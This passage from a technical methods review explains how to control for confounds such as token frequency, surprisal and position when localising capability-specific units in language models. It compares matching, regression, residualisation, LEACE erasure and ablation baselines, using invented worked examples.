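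Optimal assignment gives only one best set. Running it again on the leftover candidates produces another, but each new set will match slightly less well than the one before. Liben-Nowell and colleagues avoided this by giving every item a random weight and having the solver find the balanced selection with the lowest total weight. New weights produce a new selection that meets the same limits. LexOPS also draws items at random. According to its documentation, running the code without a random seed generates a new set for the same design, while a fixed seed reproduces the same items.

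The researcher has to make all of these choices before looking at the activations. To show why, Liben-Nowell and colleagues deliberately used data on how accurately people had recognised each word to search for balanced sets of 50 words with the most extreme results. For each of the three properties, they found one pair of sets with a strong positive effect and another with a strong negative effect. Both pairs were balanced to within 0.05 standard deviations on the control properties, so an audit could not have revealed the problem.

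In research with people, collecting data is expensive, so researchers usually have to choose the items first. With a language model, recording activations for the entire pool may take only minutes, so a researcher can look at the activations before choosing the controls. This can happen without any intention to mislead, for example when a researcher runs the localiser, finds the result disappointing, tightens a tolerance and runs it again. Saving the selection code, the seed and the list of chosen inputs before recording any activations prevents this. Matching on the studied model's own surprisal requires some of the model's output, but it doesn't require looking at any unit's response.

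### What to report

Liben-Nowell and colleagues complain that published studies usually leave unclear how the researchers selected their items. A reader needs the following to judge the balance of a localiser's inputs:

- the complete text of every target and control, including any template and start-of-text token
- the model, the tokeniser, and the source of the frequency and surprisal values
- the size of the pool, the distance measure and limits, the assignment method and the random seed
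- the number of targets discarded, and how the rest differ from the original set
- the average, standard deviation and standardised difference for each property, with plots of the distributions
- how often the same words recur

Repetition is easy to overlook because two well-balanced sets can still rely heavily on a few words. White and Arase report that the 20 most common lemmas make up 14.3% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the original BLiMP, but less than 5% in each of their own frequency bands.

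The list contains no significance tests. *A database of words and pictures for investigating phonological-semantic processing* also gives only descriptive statistics for its matched set of 100 items, citing Sassenhagen and Alday. The full text of the inputs is the most valuable item on the list, because anyone studying a model with a different tokeniser can use it to repeat the audit.

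## Adjusting for remaining differences by regression

Even carefully matched sets differ a little, and a researcher with too few good controls may have to accept larger differences. After recording the activations, the researcher can adjust for these differences with regression, which estimates how strongly each confound affects a unit and removes that contribution from the comparison. There are two ways to do this, which are easy to confuse but give different answers.

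### Joint regression and residualising

Joint regression fits the additive model from the audit, a = m + cK + bx + e, in one step. K is 1 for targets and 0 for controls, and x is the confound. The software chooses m, c and b to minimize the sum of squared errors, and the fitted c is the estimate of the capability effect.

To residualise, the researcher first regresses activation on the confound alone, ignoring whether each input is a target or a control, and subtracts the fitted values to get the residuals. The researcher then compares the residuals between targets and controls.

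For example, a unit might have a capability effect of 0.5 and a slope of 0.3 per Zipf point. If the targets are on average 2 Zipf points more frequent than the controls, with a standard deviation of 1 point within each set, the raw difference in activation is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. Joint regression estimates the slope from variation within each set, where the capability is constant. The estimated slope is 0.3, so the adjustment subtracts 0.6 from the raw difference and leaves the correct effect of 0.5.

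Residualising fits a single line through all the inputs. The inputs with frequent tokens are mostly targets, which are more active partly because of the capability, so the line is too steep. Its slope is 0.425, which removes 0.85 of the difference in activation between targets and controls and leaves only 0.25.

In general, the slope of the single line is b + cg, where g is the covariance of K and x divided by the variance of x. Subtracting the line leaves c(K − gx) + e, apart from a constant. The difference in mean residuals is the covariance of this expression with K, divided by the variance of K:

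c × (1 − cov(K, x)² / (var(K) × var(x))) = c(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between condition and confound. With two sets of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), where d is the standardised difference from the audit table.

| Standardised difference | r | Share of the effect that residualising keeps | Growth in the standard error of joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 94% | 1.03 times |
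| 1 | 0.45 | 80% | 1.12 times |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 1.41 times |
| 4.1 | 0.90 | 19% | 2.29 times |

Joint regression is unbiased if the model is correct, but it becomes less precise as r grows. The last column is 1/√(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, a researcher would need about 1,260 inputs per set to get the precision that 240 give without the confound. With several confounds, r² is the share of the variation in K that they jointly predict, so each added confound can reduce precision.

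The effect of this shrinkage on a localiser depends on how the localiser selects units. Because r depends only on the inputs, residualising multiplies every unit's joint estimate by the same factor, 1 − r². With sets of equal size, ranking units by t also gives the same order under both procedures, so a top-1% cutoff selects the same units. A significance threshold, however, can select different ones. For a capability effect of half a standard deviation and 240 inputs per set, t is about 5.5 without a confound. At r = 0.9, it is about 2.4 with joint regression and 1.0 with residualising, so a threshold of 2 would keep the unit under joint regression and drop it under residualising.

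Residualising gives the right answer, the same one as joint regression, if the researcher residualises both the activations and K on the confound, then regresses the residual activations on the residual K. This equivalence is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) compares residualisation to it.

### Residualising the wrong variable

Psycholinguists often residualise one predictor on another, leaving the measured response unchanged. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, show that this rarely does what researchers hope. They reanalysed the times 10 people took to read seven sentences, using the number of words and the number of new arguments in each sentence as predictors. The predictors correlated at 0.70, and only the number of words had a significant effect when both were in the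 model.

Wurm and Fisicaro then replaced the number of words with the part of it that the number of new arguments doesn't predict. The result for words stayed the same, including its standard error. The coefficient for new arguments went back to 1.5 seconds per argument, its value with no other predictor in the model, and its standard error fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The effect of new arguments now looked highly significant, although the analysis no longer controlled for the number of words.

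A localiser study could make the same mistake by residualising frequency on condition and entering both in the model. The condition then gets credit for everything it shares with frequency. For the unit in the example, whose true effect is 0.5, the possible analyses give:

| Analysis | Estimated capability effect |
|---|---|
| Compare raw means | 1.1 |
| Joint regression | 0.5 |
| Residualise activations on frequency, then compare means | 0.25 |
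| Residualise activations and condition on frequency | 0.5 |
| Residualise frequency on condition, then enter both | 1.1 |

None of these analyses can show that frequency is a confound. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations and the statistical test are the same whether a covariate confounds an effect or mediates it. As with matching, the researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which differences are nuisances.

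### What an imperfect measure leaves behind

Regression can adjust only for the confound as measured. Suppose a unit responds to the true frequency x and has no capability effect, and the available frequency list has reliability k. After rescaling all the variables to a standard deviation of 1, the list correlates with true frequency at √k and with the condition at r√k. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors then gives the condition a false effect of

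(r − r√k × √k) / (1 − (r√k)²) = r(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

times the effect of the confound. The table shows this leftover bias.

| Reliability of the measure | Leftover at r = 0.5 | Leftover at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7, more than half the bias remains. This is because much of the reliable variation is the difference between the two sets, while joint regression estimates the slope from variation within them, where the reliability is only 0.46. The formula for matched sets in the previous section gives the same answer, since (1 − 0.46) × 0.8 is also 0.43. Switching from matching to regression therefore doesn't solve the problem of a noisy frequency list.

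*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rise with temperature, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. The false link between ice cream and deaths remained significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

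More data makes such errors more likely because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. If an estimated effect is entirely bias, doubling the number of inputs multiplies its expected t-value by about 1.4. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 25%. Localiser studies are particularly prone to such errors because researchers can easily generate thousands of inputs.

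The correlation between two frequency lists can give a rough estimate of their reliability. The two Spanish lists that Portillo López used correlate at 0.95. If their errors were independent and equal in size, each list's reliability would also be 0.95, and the leftover at r = 0.8 would be 0.10. But two lists of everyday language can agree closely while both differ from a model's training data, so 0.95 is probably too high and 0.10 too low.

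Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error. They also suggest using these models to find the conditions under which a result holds. A researcher could repeat the adjustment for a range of plausible reliabilities and report the reliability below which the capability effect disappears.

### When the two sets do not overlap

Regression on word frequency fails more seriously with nonword controls. Suppose the words in the sentences have Zipf values between 3 and 7, while every nonword gets a floor value of 0. Frequency doesn't vary among the nonwords, so the slope comes entirely from the sentences. To compare the sets, the regression extends that line across the gap between 3 and 0, where there are no inputs.

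Consider two units. The rising unit's activation is 0 up to a Zipf value of 3 and increases by 0.3 per point above that. The flat unit's activation is 1 for anything with a Zipf value of 3 or more, and 0 for nonwords.

| Unit | Raw difference | Slope among the sentences | Amount the regression removes | Estimated capability effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | −0.9 |
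| Flat | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rising unit responds only to frequency, but the regression assigns it a large negative capability effect. The flat unit could be recognising words, or its response to frequency could level off below a Zipf value of 3. No analysis of these inputs can distinguish these explanations. The result also depends on the arbitrary floor. Raising it from 0 to 1 changes the estimate for the rising unit from −0.9 to −0.6.

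The standard error barely reflects this problem, because it accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line but is calculated as if the line stays straight where there are no data. Plotting activation against the confound, with targets and controls in different colours, makes the problem easy to see.

The token frequencies of targets and controls usually overlap at least partly. In the invented audit table, the targets had an average Zipf value of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the controls had an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Two standard deviations below the target average is 3.4, and two above the control average is 5.4. If the values are normally distributed, about 160 of the 240 targets and 83 of the 240 controls fall between these limits. Restricting the regression to these inputs avoids most of the extrapolation, but the conclusion then applies only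 to sentences with fairly rare tokens.

### Curved relations and interactions

A straight line can also be wrong where the sets overlap. Suppose a unit responds to both very common and very rare tokens, with an activation of 0.2 × (Zipf value − 4)². The targets and controls both have a mean Zipf value of 4, but the standard deviation is 1 in the targets and 2 in the controls. Their average activations are then 0.2 and 0.8. Linear adjustment leaves this difference unchanged because the average frequencies are equal. Adding the squared deviation, (Zipf value − 4)², as another confound removes the difference.

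The extra term has to match how the researcher combined activations. If the researcher averaged them over tokens, the term should be the average of the squared token values. The square of the input's average frequency can be the same for an input with uniformly ordinary tokens and one that mixes "the" with rare fragments. When the shape of the curve is unknown, the share of tokens in each frequency band is safer than a square, although each additional band makes the estimate less precise.

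In an interaction, the slope differs between targets and controls. Frequency might matter more in a nonword list than in a sentence, where context helps the model predict the next word. If the slope is 0.3 per Zipf point in the lists and 0.1 in the sentences, a unit that is 0.5 more active on sentences at a Zipf value of 3 is only 0.1 more active on them at 5, because the gap shrinks by 0.2 per point. The capability effect therefore varies with frequency, and a regression without an interaction term estimates an average that depends on which inputs are in the sets. The researcher should add the product of K and frequency to the regression and report the effect at one or more Zipf values that occur in both sets.

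### What neuroimaging learned from decoders

Neuroimaging researchers have compared balancing with regression in decoders, programs that predict a category from brain data. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 122 women and 95 men from structural brain scans, once from grey matter and once from white matter. The confound was brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5.

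| Treatment of brain size | Decoder performance |
|---|---|
| Discard people until size and gender are nearly uncorrelated | Often as good as without any control, or better |
| Regress size out of all the data, then train and test | Below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones |
| Fit the regression on the training data, then apply it to the test data | Lower than without control, but above chance |

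The results fell below chance because regressing a confound out of the whole dataset also removes much of the accidental correlation between the brain data and gender. If a measurement then correlates with gender at 0.1 in the training data, it tends to correlate at about −0.1 in the test data, so the decoder learns a relation that is reversed in the test data. In simulations with no real signal, 1,000 measurements and a confound perfectly correlated with the category, accuracy fell to 0%. Fitting the regression on the training data alone returned accuracy to chance.

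Snoek and colleagues also reject balancing, which discarded 46% of the people in the grey-matter analysis and 40% in the white-matter one. They argue that it tends to discard cases that are hard to classify. In a simulated example, which they chose because balancing helped so much, the decoder had misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the others. This evidence is not decisive, because the same pattern can arise when a confound hides a real effect and balancing correctly reveals it. In the audit example, matching on surprisal raised the t-value of unit C for that reason.

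A localiser that compares all its inputs once, by joint regression, has no test data and so avoids the below-chance problem. The problem returns if the researcher residualises all the inputs together before training a classifier on some of them, or before splitting them in half to check whether both halves select the same units. In either case, the researcher should fit the regression on one part of the data and apply its slopes to the other.

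*Family lexicon* used both selection and regression to control for name length when comparing language-model representations with brain responses to names. The researchers controlled length when choosing famous names, but could not choose the names of each participant's own friends and places. For those names, they regressed length out of the brain data, fitting the regression only on the training items.

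Fitting a regression carefully doesn't remove confounds that it leaves out. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used features from eight language models to predict brain activity, and fitted every residualising step on training data only. The features often improved on a baseline of simple nuisance variables. But in two datasets of intracranial recordings, only 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure also did better than controls such as shuffled text and random features of the same size.

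A researcher can check an adjustment by trying to predict the confound from the adjusted data. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* does this for sex and recruitment site, and also tests how well each predicts drinking on its own. For a localiser, the equivalent check is to predict token frequency from the adjusted activations on inputs not used in the fit.

### Subtracting position averages

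One adjustment specific to language models removes the effect of token position. The researcher records a unit's activations on many texts, averages them at each position, and subtracts the average for the matching position from each activation in the localiser. This doesn't assume that activation changes linearly with position, so it works for any pattern, including a steady rise or a spike at the first token.

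The averages subtracted at each position should come from texts other than the localiser's own inputs. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 times the token's position, plus 1 on every token of a target input, and the localiser uses equal numbers of 12-token targets and 24-token controls. Averages from these inputs include half of the capability effect at positions 1 to 12, so subtracting them leaves 0.5 for targets and −0.5 for controls. Only controls have tokens at positions 13 to 24, so subtracting the average leaves zero there. Averaged over each input, the adjusted activation is 0.5 for targets and −0.25 for controls, a difference of 0.75 instead of the true 1. Averages from separate ordinary text, in which the unit's activation is just 0.1 times the position, would leave the full difference of 1.

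The same idea works for frequency. A researcher can estimate each unit's frequency slope on thousands of ordinary sentences, then subtract frequency's predicted contribution from the unit's responses to the targets and controls. The slope then can't absorb any of the difference between targets and controls, so the estimate of that difference doesn't shrink. The weakness is that this assumes a unit responds to frequency in nonword lists as it does in ordinary text.

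### Projecting frequency out of surprisal

To isolate the effect of context, researchers sometimes regress surprisal on log frequency and keep the residual. How much variation remains depends on the model. Given the correlations Momen and Zarrieß found, frequency would account for roughly 19% of the variation in surprisal in the largest Pythia model and 37% in the smallest. At step 128 of the smallest model's training, it would account for 90%.

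This is residualisation of a predictor, so Wurm and Fisicaro's result applies. The residual has the same coefficient as ordinary surprisal would have in a joint regression with frequency. Only the coefficient of frequency changes, because it now includes the part of the effect that frequency shares with surprisal. Assigning the shared part to frequency is the analyst's choice, which the data don't determine. That choice affects claims about which of the two matters more, such as the finding of Opedal and colleagues (2024), cited by Momen and Zarrieß, that frequency has a stronger effect on reading times than surprisal.

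In a localiser, surprisal and frequency are usually both confounds. Projecting one out of the other then does not change the estimated capability effect, as long as both stay in the regression.

A joint regression can separate the effects of surprisal and frequency when the two are not too closely correlated. Portillo López used surprisal from the multilingual model mGPT to predict how long people looked at words in Spanish passages, and included frequency and word length in the same regression. Surprisal had a standardised effect of 0.073 with the previous 20 words as context, and 0.050 with only three. Both effects were clearly above zero, so even a little context provides information that frequency doesn't.

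### Erasing a confound from the activations

Unlike the methods so far, which adjust one unit at a time, linear erasure changes all the activations in a layer together so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen property. *LEACE* (2023) derives the form of linear erasure that changes the activations least. The derivation relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average activations. This condition is equivalent to each unit having zero covariance with the category labels.

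1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated.
2. Remove the directions that correlate with the property.
3. Reverse the rescaling.

For a single numerical confound such as frequency, these steps are equivalent to predicting frequency from the layer's activations with a linear regression, then residualising every unit on the prediction. The method can therefore adjust inputs whose frequency the researcher hasn't measured. But like ordinary residualising, it shrinks the capability effect, and r is now the correlation between the condition and the predicted frequency.

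A researcher should fit the eraser on many thousands of other tokens, because a linear regression on a layer's 4,096 units can normally fit any property of 480 inputs perfectly, even random noise. Erasing a property at one layer also leaves nonlinear traces, from which later layers may recover it. The *LEACE* paper therefore applies the method to every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing, to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech.

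He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the property to be erased is associated with the one to be kept, erasure can't remove all linear traces of the unwanted property both overall and within each category of the wanted one without also destroying the wanted property's linear signal.

The unit at the start of this section shows why. After residualising, its activation has no overall correlation with frequency. But within each set it falls by 0.125 per Zipf point, because the researcher subtracted a line that was too steep by that amount.

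He and colleagues found this in practice with image models. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE was used to erase the tube from the activations, it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall test missed this because detecting the tube from the activations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the erasure had worked. The same happened across four models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and the stronger the association, the more the overall test understated what remained.

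Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each category of the wanted property. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE and left a similar amount of tube information within each diagnosis. It resembles joint regression, which also estimates the effect of a confound within each set. A researcher could use it in a localiser by dividing the inputs into common and rare and erasing that difference separately among targets and controls.

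He and colleagues also describe a variant called SPLINCE, which erases the unwanted property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the wanted property. It may suit a classifier, but it is wrong for a localiser, because preserving each unit's covariance with the condition preserves its raw difference in means. The unit in the example would still show a difference of 1.1, of which 0.6 comes from frequency.

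## Testing whether the located components survive better controls

The simplest way to test how much an earlier result depended on its controls is to run the localiser on the same model with the old controls and again with the better ones, then count the units located both times.

### How much two located sets overlap

Two sets of 1,310 units drawn at random from a model's 131,072 share about 13 units, because each unit in the first set has a 1% chance of being in the second. Researchers report such overlaps either as a fraction of one set's size (13/1,310, or 1%) or as the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared units by the number of units in at least one set (13/2,607, or 0.5%).

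| Units shared, of 1,310 | Share of one set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (chance) | 1% | 0.5% |
| 262 | 20% | 11% |
| 655 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,048 | 80% | 67% |

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses the first scale and Han and colleagues use the second, so their figures are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 12.9% for related tasks, which is about 23% on the first scale.

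Two unrelated sets overlap more by chance when they lie in the same layers. If both fall within the same quarter of the network, they share about 52 units instead of 13. The random baseline should therefore match the located set's number of units in each layer.

The overlap also has an upper limit below 100%, because new inputs change which components are selected even when the type of control stays the same. A researcher needs to measure that limit for both designs. The values below are invented.

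| Located sets compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old controls, two separate samples | 80% | 80% |
| New controls, two separate samples | 75% | 45% |
| Old controls with new controls | 40% | 40% |

In model A, each design selects much the same units every time, so the 40% overlap between designs shows that changing the controls altered the selection. In model B, repeated selections under the new design overlap by only 45%, so 40% between designs is about as much as one could expect. Matching often makes selections less stable, because it shrinks the differences between the two sets of inputs and so lets noise affect the ranking more. More inputs would make the selection in model B more stable.

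A fixed cutoff can also exaggerate a change, since a unit that slips from rank 1,300 to rank 1,320 can drop out. Plotting each unit's t-value under the old controls against its t-value under the new ones avoids this. The old t-values should come from inputs that were not used to select the units, because selection favours units whose values happened to be too high. Wu and colleagues measured how well single neurons in a representative model distinguish one concept from others, and found a separation of about 6 standard deviations on the inputs used for selection but about 2 on new ones. A researcher who reused the selection inputs could blame the old controls for a drop that would have happened anyway.

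No published study appears to have rerun the localiser that contrasts sentences with nonword lists using controls matched jointly on token count, token frequency and surprisal, so it is unknown how many of its units would survive. There is some evidence on narrower contrasts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that the units located with BLiMP overlap significantly with those located using three other collections of sentence pairs, which differ in size, sentence length and how they were built. The agreement units therefore don't depend entirely on BLiMP's templates, but ungrammatical sentences are likely to be more surprising in all four collections.

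Two sets of units can have similar functions even when they overlap little. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared circuits in five models for five tasks about linguistic form, such as agreement, and five that need reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the form tasks had little in common, even with one another. But a circuit from one form task could perform other form tasks better than the reasoning and knowledge tasks. So when two designs select different units, the researcher should also compare which abilities the model loses when each set is removed.

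### Looking for confounds inside one condition

The second test uses only the sentences, all of which require the capability. If a located unit is more active on sentences with common words than on sentences with rare ones, the contrast between sentences and nonwords can't explain the difference.

Activations can vary with token frequency even in ordinary text. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each layer's activations in three models and scored how unusual each token was in 5,000 ordinary sentences. Rarer tokens tended to score as more unusual, and this correlation was strong in the lower layers but weaker in the upper ones. A located set with many units in early layers therefore deserves a closer check for frequency effects.

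A unit that correlates with a confound can still be kept if the confound predicts only a small part of the unit's difference in activation between sentences and nonword lists. Suppose two located units are each 0.8 standard deviations more active on sentences, and the sentences' tokens are on average 2 Zipf points more frequent. Among the sentences, the first unit's activation rises by 0.1 standard deviations per Zipf point and the second's by 0.35. Frequency then predicts a difference of 0.2 for the first unit, a quarter of the measured difference, and 0.7 for the second, nearly all of it.

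The localiser's 240 sentences are too few for this estimate. If their Zipf values have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the invented audit table, the 2-point gap is 2.5 standard deviations. The predicted difference then has a standard error of about 0.16, almost as large as the prediction for the first unit. With 5,000 sentences, the standard error falls to about 0.035.

The test can miss a confound if the property barely varies within the condition. For example, a unit that responds only to very rare fragments will show no effect of frequency in sentences without such fragments, but repeating the test within the nonword lists would reveal the effect. Similarly, if all the inputs have 12 tokens, a researcher needs to add some longer and shorter ones to test for an effect of length.

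### What four kinds of string can separate

Extra conditions can distinguish explanations that make the same prediction for sentences and nonword lists. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded their located units on four kinds of string from brain research:

- sentences
- scrambled words
- Jabberwocky sentences, such as "after the bonter melivered the perlen"
- nonword lists, which are scrambled Jabberwocky

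The sentences and nonword lists differed from those used to locate the units. The table gives the response each type of unit should show.

| The unit responds to | Sentences | Scrambled words | Jabberwocky | Nonword lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent tokens | High | High | Low | Low |
| Meanings of single words | High | High | Low | Low |
| Sentence structure | High | Low | High | Low |
| Low surprisal | High | Between | Between | Lowest |
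| Meaning of the whole sentence | High | Low | Low | Low |

Scrambling changes word order but not word frequency, so a unit tuned to frequency should respond equally to sentences and scrambled words. A unit tuned to structure should respond equally to sentences and Jabberwocky. Whether a unit tuned to low surprisal responds more to scrambled words or to Jabberwocky depends on the model, so the researcher has to measure the surprisal of both to predict it.

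The human language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to nonword lists. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the located units, averaged over ten models, but not in random units. If the located units responded only to token frequency, they would have responded as strongly to scrambled words as to sentences. But units tuned to low surprisal should produce the pattern they found.

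A mixture of different units would also produce this pattern. Suppose half the located units respond only to frequency, with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the four conditions, and the other half respond only to structure, with activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although no single unit has that profile. Researchers should therefore plot each unit's word effect against its structure effect. The word effect is the unit's average activation in the two conditions with real words minus its average in the two with nonwords. The structure effect is its average on sentences and Jabberwocky minus its average in the two scrambled conditions. In this example, the units would form two clusters, one with a word effect of 1 and no structure effect, and the other the reverse. Units that combine words and structure would show both effects.

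The table can't separate frequency from word meaning, since both predict the same row. Sentences made of rare but real words, such as those in FreqBLiMP, would help. A unit that tracks frequency should respond less to them, while a unit that tracks word meaning should respond just as strongly, provided the model knows the words. For surprisal, a researcher could compare Zhao and Brennan's nonsensical but grammatical sentences with shuffled versions of the same sentences. The two sets are about equally surprising, so only a unit that responds to something besides average surprisal should distinguish them.

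AlKhamissi and colleagues also presented arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters, each with as many tokens as the other conditions. The located units responded less to all three than to sentences, and token count can't explain the difference. Surprisal could explain the weak response to random characters, because a unit tuned to predictable text would also respond weakly to them. Code is a better test of the surprisal explanation because much of it is easy to predict, including closing brackets and repeated variable names. If the code proved no more surprising than the sentences, the weak response to it would count against that explanation.

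A researcher who reads activations at the final token, as in the localiser, can also check whether that token is equally common across conditions. It may not be, even when the complete strings contain the same words, because a sentence usually ends in a content word, while a scrambled string can end in any word, and the printed nonword list ends in "she".

### Stronger baselines for ablation

These tests don't show whether the model's performance depends on the units. A set of units can be stable without being important. Across the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found no significant relation between how consistently a set reappeared and how much damage its removal caused. Testing whether the units matter requires ablation, with a better comparison than random units.

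The ideal comparison units differ from the located ones only in their response to the capability. For each located unit, the researcher looks for an unselected unit in the same layer with a similar average activation, a similar spread, and similar slopes for frequency and surprisal within one condition. This is the same assignment problem as matching control inputs to target inputs. Suppose that disabling the located units lowers the score on a grammar benchmark by 20 points, disabling random units lowers it by 1, and disabling the units matched on confounds lowers it by 15. Sensitivity to the confounds could then account for 14 of the 19 points that separate located from random units.

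Unselected units that respond to the confounds as strongly as the selected ones may be scarce, because the original contrast has already selected many of the strongest responders. Rerunning the localiser with better controls supplies some, since the units that the old contrast selected and the new one drops are likely to include many that responded to the confounds. The researcher can disable equal numbers of dropped and retained units and compare the damage. If disabling the dropped units does as much harm, the original ablation is poor evidence of damage specific to the capability. Units just below the new cutoff could still support the capability, so it is best to use the dropped units whose t-values fell furthest.

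The method of disabling units matters too. Besides setting activations to zero or to their average, a researcher can replace them with the values they take on another input, which keeps them within their normal range. Han and colleagues tried all three on the neurons that matter most for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Replacement value | Fall in accuracy on other language tasks | Fall on tasks in other domains |
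|---|---|---|
| Value from the other version of the problem | 19.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Zero | 8.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Average | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |

The damage is selective with each method, but its size varies threefold. The first method does the most damage, partly because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. If one study reports a fall of 20 points and another a fall of 6, the difference may therefore be due only to the choice of replacement.

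### Arithmetic units that matter for beliefs

Comparing the units found for two capabilities is also a demanding baseline. If the arithmetic localiser finds units for arithmetic and the false-belief localiser finds units for reasoning about beliefs, each set should matter most for its own tasks. With these localisers, AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for beliefs in only four.

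Jamaa and colleagues found that disabling the top units from these contrasts did no more damage than disabling low-activation or random units, and that disabling the low-activation units did more damage on one mathematics benchmark. They also tested belief reasoning on three collections of stories or dialogues. On all three, disabling the top units from the arithmetic contrast lowered accuracy more than disabling those from the belief contrast.

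These localisers have weak specificity, but the experiment doesn't identify which confound, if any, is responsible. The arithmetic sets differ in number size, share of digits and, under some tokenisers, length. Any of these differences could lead the localisers to select units that many tasks need.

The belief localiser uses only 10 stories per set, so a unit that really differs between the sets by half a standard deviation has an average t of only 1.1. Among units with no real difference, 1% exceed 2.55 by chance, which is more than a thousand units in a model with 131,072. Much of the belief set could therefore be noise, in which case it would behave like a random set.

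The low-activation units are also an unusual baseline. If the ranking keeps the sign of the difference, its bottom end contains the units that respond most strongly to the control inputs. For the arithmetic localiser, those inputs are easy sums, which a model probably also needs to be able to do for mathematics.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest running a second belief contrast, for example 48 stories about physical or emotional pain against 48 versions without pain, and keeping the units that both contrasts select. This would remove most of the noise, since two unrelated top-1% sets share only about 13 units. It would remove a confound only if the two contrasts don't share it. If the target stories are longer in both, both contrasts will select units that respond to length.

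### Closer controls on 46 tasks

Han and colleagues found much stronger specificity with a different method. They built minimal pairs for 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. One pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and ranked neurons by attribution patching, the estimate of causal effect described earlier.

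For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the correct answer. The Jaccard overlap between these sets of neurons averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they didn't.

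These averages give each pair of tasks equal weight, and formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. The domains differ considerably:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Fall in accuracy on its other tasks | Fall on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 9.9% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
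| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average fall within a domain is about 19% when each domain has equal weight. The difference between the last two columns is not statistically significant for social reasoning (p = 0.074), so the evidence is weakest for the capability closest to the one the false-belief localiser targets.

The supplement describes several controls, including one for length. Han and colleagues discarded pairs whose two versions had different numbers of tokens. They report no matching on frequency or surprisal. This probably matters little for subject–verb agreement, where only the number of one noun changes. Other pairs change the whole scene, for example from a rubber duck dropped in a bath to an iron chain dropped in a swimming pool, so the words can differ in many ways. Attribution patching gives some protection, because a neuron that responds to a rare word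 gets a high score only if it also affects the choice of answer.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and templates, which could explain why their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by the best similarity measure scored 0.39. When they predicted overlap from both prompt similarity and whether two tasks share a domain, sharing a domain still raised overlap by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures, but by only 0.14 with sentence embeddings. Every similarity measure is imperfect, so some of that 0.14 could still come from wording.

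Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. The analysis separated language from the rest, but found little separation among the three kinds of reasoning. They argue that if shared wording caused the separation among kinds of reasoning, it would have appeared in GPT-2 as well. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because GPT-2 mostly gives the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its attribution scores on those tasks may therefore be largely noise, and noisy rankings overlap little whatever the wording.

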